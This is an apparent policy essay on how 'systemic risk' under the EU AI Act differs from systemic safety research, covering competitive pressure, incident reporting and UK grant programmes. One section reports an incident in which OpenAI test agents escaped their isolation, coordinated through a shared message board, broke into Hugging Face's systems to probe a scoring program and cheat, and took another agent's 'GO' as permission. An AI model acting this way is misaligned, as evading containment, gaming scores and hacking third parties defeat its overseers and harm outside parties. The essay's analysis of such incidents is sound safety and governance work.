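Competitive pressure is a clear example of a systemic hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that a team under such pressure may skimp on safety or overlook warnings, and that rivals may lead each other to lower their standards. They treat this pressure as an operational risk for a company, and an AI arms race as a risk for society as a whole.

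Competitive pressure is not a systemic risk in the Act's sense, because it is not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies that make much simpler products face it too. Providers also have no duty to make the industry less competitive.

The Act may still limit the damage. If all three companies must evaluate their models properly before release, none falls behind by doing so. But signatories of the Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that can no longer shorten its tests might respond to the same competitive pressure by accepting more risk.

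Safety work can be expensive for a company racing its rivals. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it paused part of its training, moved staff to safety and security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason not to pause, even when pausing would be wise.

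### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The tests used fewer safeguards than OpenAI uses for its customers. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but many got round both restrictions. They left messages for each other through a shared software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model behind most of the incident was a research model for internal use only.

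*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack developed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. The three researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to cheat.

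The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check their method, and they attacked Hugging Face's systems to find out more about the scoring. According to OpenAI, its version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The models themselves were part of the cause. OpenAI identifies four patterns of behaviour: cheating, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. Complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had reinforced them. Some agents identified the attack as probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

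Much of the rest of the problem lay in the systems and people around the agents. The shared service had unknown flaws. OpenAI has programs that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know that the message board existed. Hugging Face's dataset processing also had flaws, which it has since fixed.

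The evidence about the agents is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment from it, and obtained more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that the report indicates any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or how it plans to prevent another, so most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

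OpenAI also tested the safeguards and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. But the number of agents also matters. If 5 percent of 20,000 runs would otherwise include an attempted attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten such runs. In July, one agent's message board drew in hundreds of other agents.

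It is hard to separate a model from its surroundings here, because each agent's surroundings included the other agents. In OpenAI's account, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI could train agents to distrust such messages, which would be alignment work, or block the messages, which would be closer to systemic safety. It probably needs to do both. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

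The incident passes the research test and, by type, also belongs in the Act's category, since cyber offence and loss of control are both among the Code's four risks. It is less certain that the Act covered the research model. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if the company never releases it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private data from Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, it would find it harder to rely on the research exclusion.

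### Why neither aim guarantees the other

A provider can meet its duties under the Act while systemic hazards grow. Suppose criminals use a company's model in 40 attacks on hospitals a year, and 10 percent of the attacks succeed. The company improves its filters, which cuts the number of attacks to 20. Meanwhile, hospitals postpone software updates to save money, and the share of attacks that succeed rises to 30 percent:

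Before: 40 × 0.1 = 4 successful attacks a year

After: 20 × 0.3 = 6 successful attacks a year

The company has halved the number of attacks that involve its model, but successful attacks have risen by half.

A defender of the Act could reply that the company still has obligations. Signatories of the Code must consider how vulnerable the environment is, and they must update their Model Report if a serious incident undermines their reasoning, as six successful attacks on hospitals might well do. This is a good reply for hazards that increase the risk from the provider's own model. But the company might still judge the risk acceptable under its own criteria. If it did not, it could restrict the model further but not make the hospitals install their updates.

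The reply is weaker for hazards with no clear link to one provider's model. If competition leads every company to test less, each may still meet its own criteria. Attacks that use older or specialised models may also increase without affecting any leading provider's assessment. The claim therefore holds, though the Code makes it harder for a provider to ignore hazards that affect the risk from its own model.

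The Hugging Face incident does not prove the claim, because nobody has established that OpenAI was meeting its duties at the time. The Commission also had no power to enforce those duties until 2 August.

Systemic safety can improve without changing any model's legal status. The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities or a decision by the Commission, and repairing a hospital's software changes neither. After the July attack, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and improved its alerts so that a serious warning now reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. Its systems are presumably harder to break into, but the legal status of OpenAI's models has not changed.

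Article 51, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives technological development, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, as the reason for amending the compute threshold. Stronger defences are not among the examples, though they could in theory affect the classification if the Commission raised the threshold once society had adapted to what current models can do.

Safer surroundings are more likely to change a provider's risk assessment. If the hospitals installed their updates, the company in the example might find the risk acceptable with less restrictive filters. Its model would still be in the category, and the company would still have to assess the risk.

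### Where the two overlap

Cybersecurity is the largest area of overlap. According to Mondaq, the AI Office's first formal requests for information covered the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks. OpenAI says it is isolating its test machines more strictly and tightening access to its weights. Both measures would help a provider meet its duties under Article 55, and a safety researcher would recommend them for the same reasons.

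In July, the agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, JFrog's software and Hugging Face's systems. Article 55 requires a provider to secure its model and its own infrastructure, so the legal duty covers only some of these weaknesses. Systemic safety research could help all three companies.

Incident reporting also serves both aims, because other companies and the authorities can learn about hazards they would not have found themselves. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The Commission has since published a template for reporting serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report, which may make companies less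 reluctant to report incidents.

Companies can also tell the Commission about incidents informally. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Formal reporting can be uneven, as two other incidents involving OpenAI show. In one, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board between May and July. Four security experts attributed 14,666 edits to them. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about this, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed none about the "RubyGems" incident. Euractiv adds that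 the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider must report it.

Researchers have reason to want reports of less serious incidents too, because an agent that escapes a test without doing damage may reveal the same weakness as one that breaks into a hospital. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

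Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably object to the term "root cause", since they recommend asking how several factors contributed to a failure. Outside experts could still ask this in the investigation METR proposes, because they would have access to the training data as well as the models. To explain an incident like the one in July, the experts would also need to examine how warnings moved through the company.

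Those warnings concern risk culture, the third area of overlap. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe safety culture as the attitudes and beliefs about safety held by the people who create a system, and the Code requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble weeks before the attack, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules about when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a test or training run. For the most severe alerts, the people on duty should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider could more easily check whether staff follow this rule than whether they have a healthy attitude to risk. However, alarm fatigue could weaken the rule if most alerts are false.

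Employees also need somewhere to report serious warnings that managers or colleagues ignore. They can now use the AI Office's whistleblower channel, and the office may then ask the company for its records. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission is adding 38 people to the office to monitor companies.

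## How are the two meanings confused in policy discussion?

Some writers on AI policy cite the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but leave out its most restrictive condition, that the risk be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Without that condition, almost any large social harm from AI would count as a systemic risk. This mistake is fairly clear in two research papers written to help regulators and standards bodies.

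Good examples of other confusions are harder to find. A few published phrases could almost be read as saying that a model's legal classification proves it is dangerous. The evidence that people think testing models makes society secure is an ambiguous headline and a badly placed sentence. None of the writers quoted below treats research on society's resilience as compliance with the Act, though it is easy to see how someone could. A handful of documents can show that confusion occurs, but not how common it is.

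### A missing condition

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a long catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI and how to manage it, written so that people drafting standards and codes of practice could copy the text directly. Its glossary defines a systemic risk as one that "threatens aspects of society", such as public health or fundamental rights, and whose harms can spread rapidly across the value chain.

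The glossary's definition leaves out two of the three conditions in Article 3(65), those on high-impact capabilities and on the Union market. It also adds the word "rapidly", which makes it narrower than the Act in that respect, since the Act requires only that the risk can spread at scale. If doctors at thousands of hospitals gradually lost their skill at reading X-rays because a leading model did it for them, the harm would be widespread but not rapid.

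The missing condition on capabilities matters more. In the earlier example, an older model and a leading one would each cause 300 million euros of damage a year through discrimination. This risk is systemic under the glossary's definition, because it threatens fundamental rights and can spread through many products, but not under the level reading of the Act, because the leading model does no more damage than the older one. A standards writer who relied on the glossary would wrongly conclude that the provider has to treat the risk as systemic.

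Gipiškis and colleagues do mention the condition in the next paragraph, where they give high-impact capabilities as a reason for classifying a model as one with systemic risk. But they apply the condition only to the model, so a reader could think that all the serious social risks of such a model are systemic.

It is unclear whether the shortened definition has had any effect. Gipiškis and colleagues put their catalogue in the public domain, so anyone may copy it without giving credit, but their public-domain declaration does not cover the glossary. A standard could therefore include an entry on bias or privacy without any definition of systemic risk. That would make confusion more likely, though nobody has shown that it has happened.

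### A taxonomy of large-scale harm

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) quote the Act's full definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They then say, in a single sentence, that they adopt it and that systemic risk in their paper "refers to large-scale societal risks". In the abstract, they attribute this broader meaning to the Act itself.

The broader meaning also shaped their search of the academic literature. They took search terms from the Act's wording and examples, and from earlier papers on large-scale harm. A document had to mention "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "general purpose AI", along with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" or "societal impact". They tested two versions on up to 200 results per database. About 25 percent of results were relevant when the search required exact phrases and 13 percent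 when the words could appear separately, so they used exact phrases.

The search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and kept 112, and a closer check reduced these to 86. Uuk and colleagues used a rapid review of the 86 to draw up 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risk.

The selection criteria covered language, type of publication and relevance to AI and systemic risk, but did not require a risk to be higher for the most advanced models. A paper on the societal impact of face recognition could therefore have passed this search without mentioning a general-purpose model.

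The 13 categories are correspondingly broad. They include loss of control and weapons, but also environmental damage, harm to animals and the failure of governments to regulate AI effectively. A failure to regulate seems unlikely to be specific to a model's capabilities.

The 50 sources include both dangers in models, such as the ability to make pathogens more lethal, and dangers around them, such as races between developers, excessive trust in automated advice and dependence on a few suppliers. Hendrycks and Mazeika would call a race between developers a systemic hazard. A mixed list is reasonable because signatories of the Code of Practice also have to consider conditions outside the model. But it would be a mistake to infer that every harm in the 13 categories is a systemic risk that a provider must assess.

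The taxonomy is partly defensible because Uuk and colleagues drew on recital 110, where lawmakers mentioned discriminatory content, democratic processes and disruptions of critical sectors. Much of the taxonomy would fit the Act under the presence reading, the broadest of the three. But even under that reading, a study of AI in general would not show that general-purpose models pose the risk.

Uuk and colleagues call the taxonomy purely descriptive and do not judge how plausible the risks are. However, they present its alignment with the Act's definition as a strength, particularly for policymakers and for companies working under the law, who are the readers most affected by the missing condition.

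### A survey that included bias

Eight days before the taxonomy appeared, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) published *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a survey of experts on how companies could reduce systemic risks. They started with measures from the literature, and 15 people rated an early list of 37 before a workshop in June 2024. They then cut the list to 27 and invited 303 experts to take part, of whom 76 (25 percent) responded.

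The experts rated each measure against four risks: disruptions of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and a combined category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and other serious threats to public health. They were told to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator checked their work.

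Under those assumptions, the experts approved of many measures. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For measures taken before release, the range was 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments and 62 to 87 percent for independent audits. At least 91 percent considered each measure technically feasible.

These are opinions about how measures would work in favourable conditions. The experts rated all four risks, though only about 14 of the 76 specialised in discrimination and bias. Only about six worked in industry, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have missed practical difficulties.

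Uuk and colleagues assumed in their survey that bias is a systemic risk and did not ask respondents whether it is one. They describe the four categories as "specified in the AI Act", but the categories correspond to examples in recital 110, and a risk must still meet the conditions in Article 3(65) to count as systemic under the Act. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the survey as evidence that experts consider bias a systemic risk in the legal sense.

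The final Code of July 2025 divided the risks differently:

| Risk in the 2024 survey | Treatment in the 2025 Code |
|---|---|
| Disruptions of critical sectors | Mandatory where the model enables large-scale cyberattacks; otherwise the company decides whether the risk is systemic |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | Mandatory where they result from harmful manipulation |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious threats to public health | Mandatory for the four named types; the company has to consider other threats to health |
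| Harmful bias and discrimination | The company has to consider it but may conclude that it is not systemic |
| Loss of control (not a separate category) | Mandatory |

Both studies appeared in November 2024, when the first draft of the Code still had large-scale discrimination on its mandatory list. A reader who finds them today could therefore easily mistake their broader meaning of "systemic risk" for the current one.

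The measures changed less than the risks. The Code requires companies to assess risks before release and to report serious incidents, both of which the experts had rated highly. An important exception is who sets the threshold at which a company must stop. In the survey, it would be a third party such as a regulator, which 51 to 78 percent of the experts thought would be effective, but under the Code each company sets its own criteria.

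This overlap does not show that the survey influenced the Code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the survey and was also involved in the Code, but the authors state that the survey began earlier and was unrelated to that work.

### A classification mistaken for a finding

Gipiškis and colleagues write that models trained with more than 10^25 operations are "presumed to pose systemic risk". The Act instead presumes that such models have high-impact capabilities. Models with these capabilities are normally classified as models "with systemic risk", so the phrase is close to the truth, and lawmakers encouraged it by choosing that name. But it suggests that someone has judged the model to be dangerous, when the presumption is based on the amount of computation used to train it.

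A company that plans a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission before there is a model to test. A newspaper report that the EU had found the new model dangerous would then be wrong, because the Commission would have received only an estimate of the training run's size.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, come closer to treating the category as evidence. They argue that AI developers should document their safety work more thoroughly, and that courts may already consider voluntary standards when deciding whether a developer was negligent. They say they demonstrate that "frontier AI already poses systemic risks requiring expanded duties of care", although their abstract refers only to "potential" systemic risks. In support, they point out that a general-purpose model's capabilities can be dangerous whatever its intended use, and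 that the EU recognises this by imposing duties based on computation and capability.

The EU's rules cover the models lawmakers thought worth supervising, so being covered does not show that a model is dangerous. Kierans and colleagues' paper is only a partial example of the confusion, because it describes the compute presumption correctly and also cites research on deceptive behaviour in AI, so its argument does not depend on the classification alone.

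A bigger problem is that the paper uses "systemic" in two senses. The word refers to the legal category when the paper discusses the Act, but to technologies whose failures "could exceed traditional compensation mechanisms", as a reactor meltdown could, when it compares AI with nuclear power. A model can be in the legal category without posing a danger on that scale.

Their own account of negligence shows why the difference matters. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. The reasoning rested on a comparison of the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost. A court that applied this reasoning to an AI developer would compare the cost of a missing precaution with the harm it could have prevented, and the model's classification would not provide either figure.

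### What a model test leaves out

In May 2024 the British government announced grants for research on how institutions and infrastructure could adapt to AI. The headline of the announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, ends with the words "AI safety testing", which would lead a reader to expect the money to pay for tests of AI models. One example in the announcement is curbing fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them, instead of on the models that generate them.

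In the announcement, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that evaluation systems for models were now in place and that the next phase needed to make AI safe "across the whole of society". Someone who read only the headline might conclude instead that the government planned to protect society by testing models.

The programme belonged to the AI Safety Institute, a government research body that changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines the field as dealing with risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models". Staff then write that they must map priority research areas, and that these "include evaluations of dangerous capabilities and safeguards". Taken literally, a field that looks beyond models would include testing them. In the next sentence, however, staff write that they are now expanding their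 focus to systemic impact, so the list probably describes the work they were already doing.

Elsewhere on the same page, the AI Security Institute clearly distinguishes evaluations of dangerous capabilities from systemic safety research. The evaluations test whether a model can support cyberattacks, while systemic safety research examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to those attacks and how to reduce that vulnerability.

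An example with invented figures shows why a government needs both. Suppose testers find that a model can break into a hospital records program in 30 percent of attempts, but only if the hospital has not installed the latest update. An attacker then uses the model once against each of a country's 200 hospitals. The expected number of break-ins depends on how many hospitals lack the update:

2 hospitals without the update: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 break-ins

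150 hospitals without the update: 150 × 0.3 = 45 break-ins

The test result is the same, but the expected damage is 75 times greater when most hospitals have skipped the update. A government that knew only the test result could not tell whether it faced a minor problem or a national emergency.

The headline and the misplaced list could both mislead a hurried reader. Neither is evidence that officials relied on model tests to protect society, and the programme itself suggests they did not.

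### The UK's systemic safety grants

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, describes systemic AI safety as the attempt to "safeguard societies and key infrastructure within them" from the risks of AI deployment. This partly reverses the original aim of protecting AI systems from their surroundings, though Hendrycks and Mazeika had already moved in this direction by including malicious use.

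The British meaning is therefore closer to the Act's, which also concerns harm that models cause to society. The two differ mainly in who deals with that harm. The Act places duties on the provider, while the Institute looks for remedies in places like hospitals, schools and financial markets.

The vocabulary overlaps too. In its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, from May 2024, the AI Safety Institute promised to prioritise practical approaches to "significant systemic risks from AI". A reader who knew the phrase from EU law might think Britain was funding research on the Act's category, but the programme was broader. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* includes the possibility that transport systems using AI, for instance to predict traffic, could all fail at once. The Act's category would not cover a program that only predicts traffic, because it is not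 a general-purpose model.

The Institute excluded work on the models themselves. For example, an applicant who wanted to reduce misinformation could get money to help people trust legitimate content, but not to make a model's answers more accurate.

The programme was worth £8.5 million. Its first phase opened on 15 October 2024 with £4 million for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The AI Security Institute wanted research on problems likely to arise within two to five years. It received over 300 applications, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. More than 150 outside reviewers reduced these to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the Institute chose 20.

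Most of the chosen projects fit the definition easily. Researchers at the University of Nottingham set out to develop ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. A team at the Alan Turing Institute studied how AI-generated disinformation could lead to public disorder during a security incident.

Some of the AI Security Institute's choices suggest that the rule against work on models was flexible. One of its themes was to improve AI decision theory so that systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which sounds like alignment research. Another project was about evaluating and certifying AI agents that operate computers. Such work may well protect the people around the agents, but it is hard to separate from work on the models.

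Two project titles contain "systemic risk" or "systemic risks". One project, at Coventry University, is about using AI-generated data to develop self-driving cars. If many manufacturers trained their cars on data from the same source, the cars might all overlook the same kind of obstacle, much as banks with similar assets can suffer a common shock. But a program that only drives a car, like the one that predicts traffic, falls outside the Act's category. The other project, at Queen Mary University of London, is about workplace skills "to counter systemic risks".

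The Institute planned to use the first phase's results to decide what to fund in a second. In spring 2025, the AI Security Institute reported on its *Grants* page that applications had closed and the 20 projects were under way. Its later material on societal resilience and alignment does not mention a second phase, so it is unclear what became of the remaining £4.5 million.

Work on the subject has continued under the name "societal resilience". The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* introduces a Societal Resilience Team with four priorities: excessive reliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. The team pays for outside research through the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers up to £200,000 per project. One of its aims is to study how individual harms could "cascade into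 systemic crises", which is close to the older meaning from finance.

According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, an international fund for alignment research launched in 2025 awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. That is nearly seven times the budget for the first phase of the systemic safety grants, though other governments, companies and charities also support the fund. In August 2026 the Institute still expected to run more academic grant programmes, but it had not announced one on systemic safety there.

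### Resilience research and legal duties

An AI provider could confuse systemic safety research with its duties under the Act. For example, it might pay for a project that helps hospitals install software updates, then announce that it has dealt with its systemic risk. The project might prevent more attacks than another filter on the model would, and the provider could even use the results in its risk assessment under the Code. But it would still have all four of its duties under Article 55.

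The British programme did not encourage this mistake. Its guide for applicants and project examples do not present the research as a way to comply with the AI Act. The examples mention another EU law, the Digital Services Act, but only as a possible model for monitoring how people use AI for legal and medical advice.

Uuk and colleagues address the subject more directly when they present their taxonomy as a contribution to the guidance that providers will use to comply with the Act. This is reasonable because research can improve such guidance. A provider would be wrong only if it treated the research as a substitute for following the guidance or otherwise meeting its duties.

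### Four questions for any sentence

A reader who meets the word "systemic" can usually work out its meaning by asking four questions:

- What is systemic? It may be a legal category of risk, a hazard in an organisation, damage across a whole society, or a failure that spreads from one institution to another.
- Where does the danger start? It may start in a model's capabilities, in how people use the model, or in the conditions around it.
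- Who must act? It may be a provider, a regulator, a hospital or nobody in particular.
- Under what authority? It may be a law, a voluntary code, a grant agreement or only the writer's opinion.

The answers differ even between sentences that look alike:

| Statement | What is systemic? | Where does the danger start? | Who must act? | Under what authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers must assess systemic risks under Article 55 | A legal category of risk | In the capabilities of the most advanced models | The provider | The AI Act |
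| The UK will fund approaches to "systemic risks from AI" | Damage to society and its infrastructure | In the deployment of AI | Nobody, unless they accept a grant | The grant agreement |
| Frontier AI "already poses systemic risks" (Kierans and colleagues) | Partly the legal category, partly the scale of a possible disaster | In the development of powerful models | Developers | Negligence law, if courts agree |

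Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for the British government. A summary on a separate website, the AI Governance Tracker, sorts the report's findings into misuse, structural and societal risks. These groups are not the same as the Act's category of systemic risk, and the report does not make policy recommendations. A campaigner could cite the report as evidence that a risk is serious, but would need another source to show that a company has a legal duty to reduce it.

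## Should the Act's "systemic risk" depend on a model's capabilities?

A model's capabilities are a reasonable basis for deciding which companies should have extra duties, but the Act also uses them to decide what counts as a systemic risk, and they are a poor basis for that. Under Article 3(65), a harm that spreads through thousands of products may not count as systemic if older models cause just as much of it. Hacker and colleagues call this a conceptual error, because less advanced models can also do serious harm across society. Engineers who study accidents go further and argue that nobody can establish safety by looking at a model alone. The Act's defenders can reply that someone has to be responsible, and that the provider is easy to identify and can act early.

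### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues collected definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety, climate research and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them:

- The harm affects a large part of a system.
- It is collective, so the damage exceeds the sum of what individuals lose.
- It may be impossible to reverse.
- The system is so interconnected that effects can cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

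None of these criteria concerns how advanced a model is. The same is true of the four levels at which, in their account, a systemic risk can arise:

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations rely on one model and inherit its errors | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once |
| Several models | Separate models fail together because they have similar data or designs | Trading models all sell in a falling market |
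| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | Police use a program trained on biased records to decide where to patrol |

The Act's definition works best for risks that come from a single model. Suppose three banks use trading models from three different providers, and all three models sell the same bonds on the same morning. Each provider could have tested its own model thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the danger comes from the similarity between the models, which no provider can detect by examining only its own.

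### Hallucinations as a test case

Hacker and colleagues test their criteria on discrimination, environmental damage and hallucinations. Hallucinations show the difference from the Act most clearly. An isolated false statement is not systemic in their framework, even when it seriously harms one person, as when ChatGPT wrongly linked a Norwegian man to child murder. Hallucinations become systemic when plausible falsehoods reach people across the Union and influence their decisions. The collective harm is a loss of trust in shared sources of information, including evidence in court. This loss is hard to reverse because correcting one falsehood does not restore trust.

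Hallucination is hard to classify as a systemic risk under the Act because better models tend to hallucinate less. Hacker and colleagues cite a study of references for systematic reviews that found hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but GPT-4's lower rate illustrates the problem, since the level reading requires a risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. They see only a "narrow road" to counting hallucinations, by arguing that an advanced model may present its errors more convincingly.

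There may be another way to count them. Suppose people ask the older model for a million references a day and the newer one for two million:

Older model: 1,000,000 × 0.40 = 400,000 false references

Newer model: 2,000,000 × 0.29 = 580,000 false references

The newer model is more accurate but produces more errors in total, and would do so whenever people used it at least 1.4 times as much as the older one. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination, concluding that it counts as a systemic risk under the Act partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. If wider use makes discrimination "specific to" advanced capabilities, it should do the same for hallucinations. If wider use doesn't count, because popularity is not a capability, their conclusion about discrimination is also in doubt.

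Their environmental example has a similar weakness. They argue that environmental damage qualifies because the most advanced models use far more energy and water. But that consumption depends on a model's size and computing needs, so an inefficient model with mediocre abilities could do just as much damage.

All three examples pass the test in Hacker and colleagues' own framework, but the framework doesn't specify how many of the four criteria a risk must meet, or how large or irreversible the harm must be. It separates an isolated error from a mass harm, but gives a regulator little help in deciding which mass harms to leave out.

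### Separating the definition from the scope

Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act should define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and state separately which models the duties in Article 55 cover. Lawmakers could still limit those duties to models above a certain training compute or benchmark score, to models released after a given date, or to providers above a certain size. Such limits can spare small companies, provide clear rules and focus enforcement on the most likely sources of harm, without implying that other models are harmless.

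Similarly, a city might inspect only restaurants with more than fifty seats because it has few inspectors. People wouldn't conclude from this that smaller restaurants can't cause food poisoning, but they might if the city defined food poisoning as an illness specific to large restaurants.

Under the proposal, the provider of a popular but less capable model could no longer contest designation by arguing that the model's risks are not specific to advanced capabilities.

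However, the definition also determines which risks a provider must assess. If lawmakers dropped the capability condition and kept the compute threshold, the Act would cover the same companies but require them to assess more risks. Hacker and colleagues would welcome this, since they want assessments to include discrimination, misinformation and climate effects. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter probably would not, because they wanted its duties limited to risks specific to frontier models.

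Lawmakers would therefore have to decide what a systemic risk is, which providers have duties, and which systemic risks those providers must assess. They could define systemic risk broadly and still limit which providers have duties and which risks those providers must assess.

### Did lawmakers do better with online platforms?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, also requires some companies to assess systemic risks. The requirement applies to online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

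The DSA lists four groups of systemic risks without defining the term: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must also consider how their design choices, such as how they recommend posts, contribute to these risks.

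Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA's duties do not depend on how advanced a platform is, and a company need not show an effect on the Union market. The AI Act's market condition is especially hard to justify because both laws rest on the same treaty article about the internal market.

The number of users is also a more stable standard than capability relative to the frontier. A model can fall behind the frontier while keeping all its users, whereas a platform that drops below 45 million users can reach fewer people than before.

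These are real advantages for harms that grow with the size of the audience. For instance, the DSA explicitly covers discrimination. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that it covers hallucinations less completely, because it covers them only on very large platforms and search engines. Suppose a model gives a million people the wrong election date through a very large search engine, and another million through a separate chatbot app. The DSA would cover the search engine's errors but not necessarily the app's. Hacker and colleagues note that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search service under the DSA, which would extend coverage to that service.

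Reach is a poor guide to rare disasters. Take two models, again with invented figures. One has 50 million monthly users, and each month one user in a million suffers a loss of 10,000 euros because of it. The other has only 2,000 users, but each has a one in ten million chance per month of using it to cause a disaster that costs 100 billion euros:

Popular model: 50,000,000 × 0.000001 × €10,000 = €500,000 a month

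Rarely used model: 2,000 × 0.0000001 × €100 billion = €20 million a month

A threshold of 45 million users would cover the popular model but not the other one, which has forty times the expected damage. A user count also comes too late for such a risk, because a company can measure its audience only after people start using the product.

The DSA's lack of a definition also has drawbacks. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who say it leaves the meaning of systemic risk open to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. They also reject a "you-know-it-when-you-see-it" approach to systemic risk in AI, so it is odd that they prefer the DSA's open list as a model. The better reason to prefer the DSA is that it uses the number of users to determine which companies have duties, but not to decide what a systemic risk is.

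Both laws also apply when a company builds a model into a very large platform. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, authorities should presume that the platform's risk management under the DSA also fulfills the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. Someone testing Grok alone could discover that it makes sexual images of real people but not learn how fast X would spread them.

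### Can anyone judge a model's safety in isolation?

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between people, machines and organisations. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) applies it to accidents as different as the friendly-fire shootdown of an American helicopter and the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. Researchers in this tradition treat safety as a property of the whole system, so testing one component cannot establish it.

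Suppose a hospital uses a model to calculate doses of a drug, at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A child weighs 20 kilograms, but the records program sends the weight in pounds, as "44". The model multiplies 44 by 10 and recommends 440 milligrams instead of 200, and a tired doctor approves it. The overdose results from how the two programs and the doctor work together, since the model's arithmetic is correct and the records program sends the figure its makers intended.

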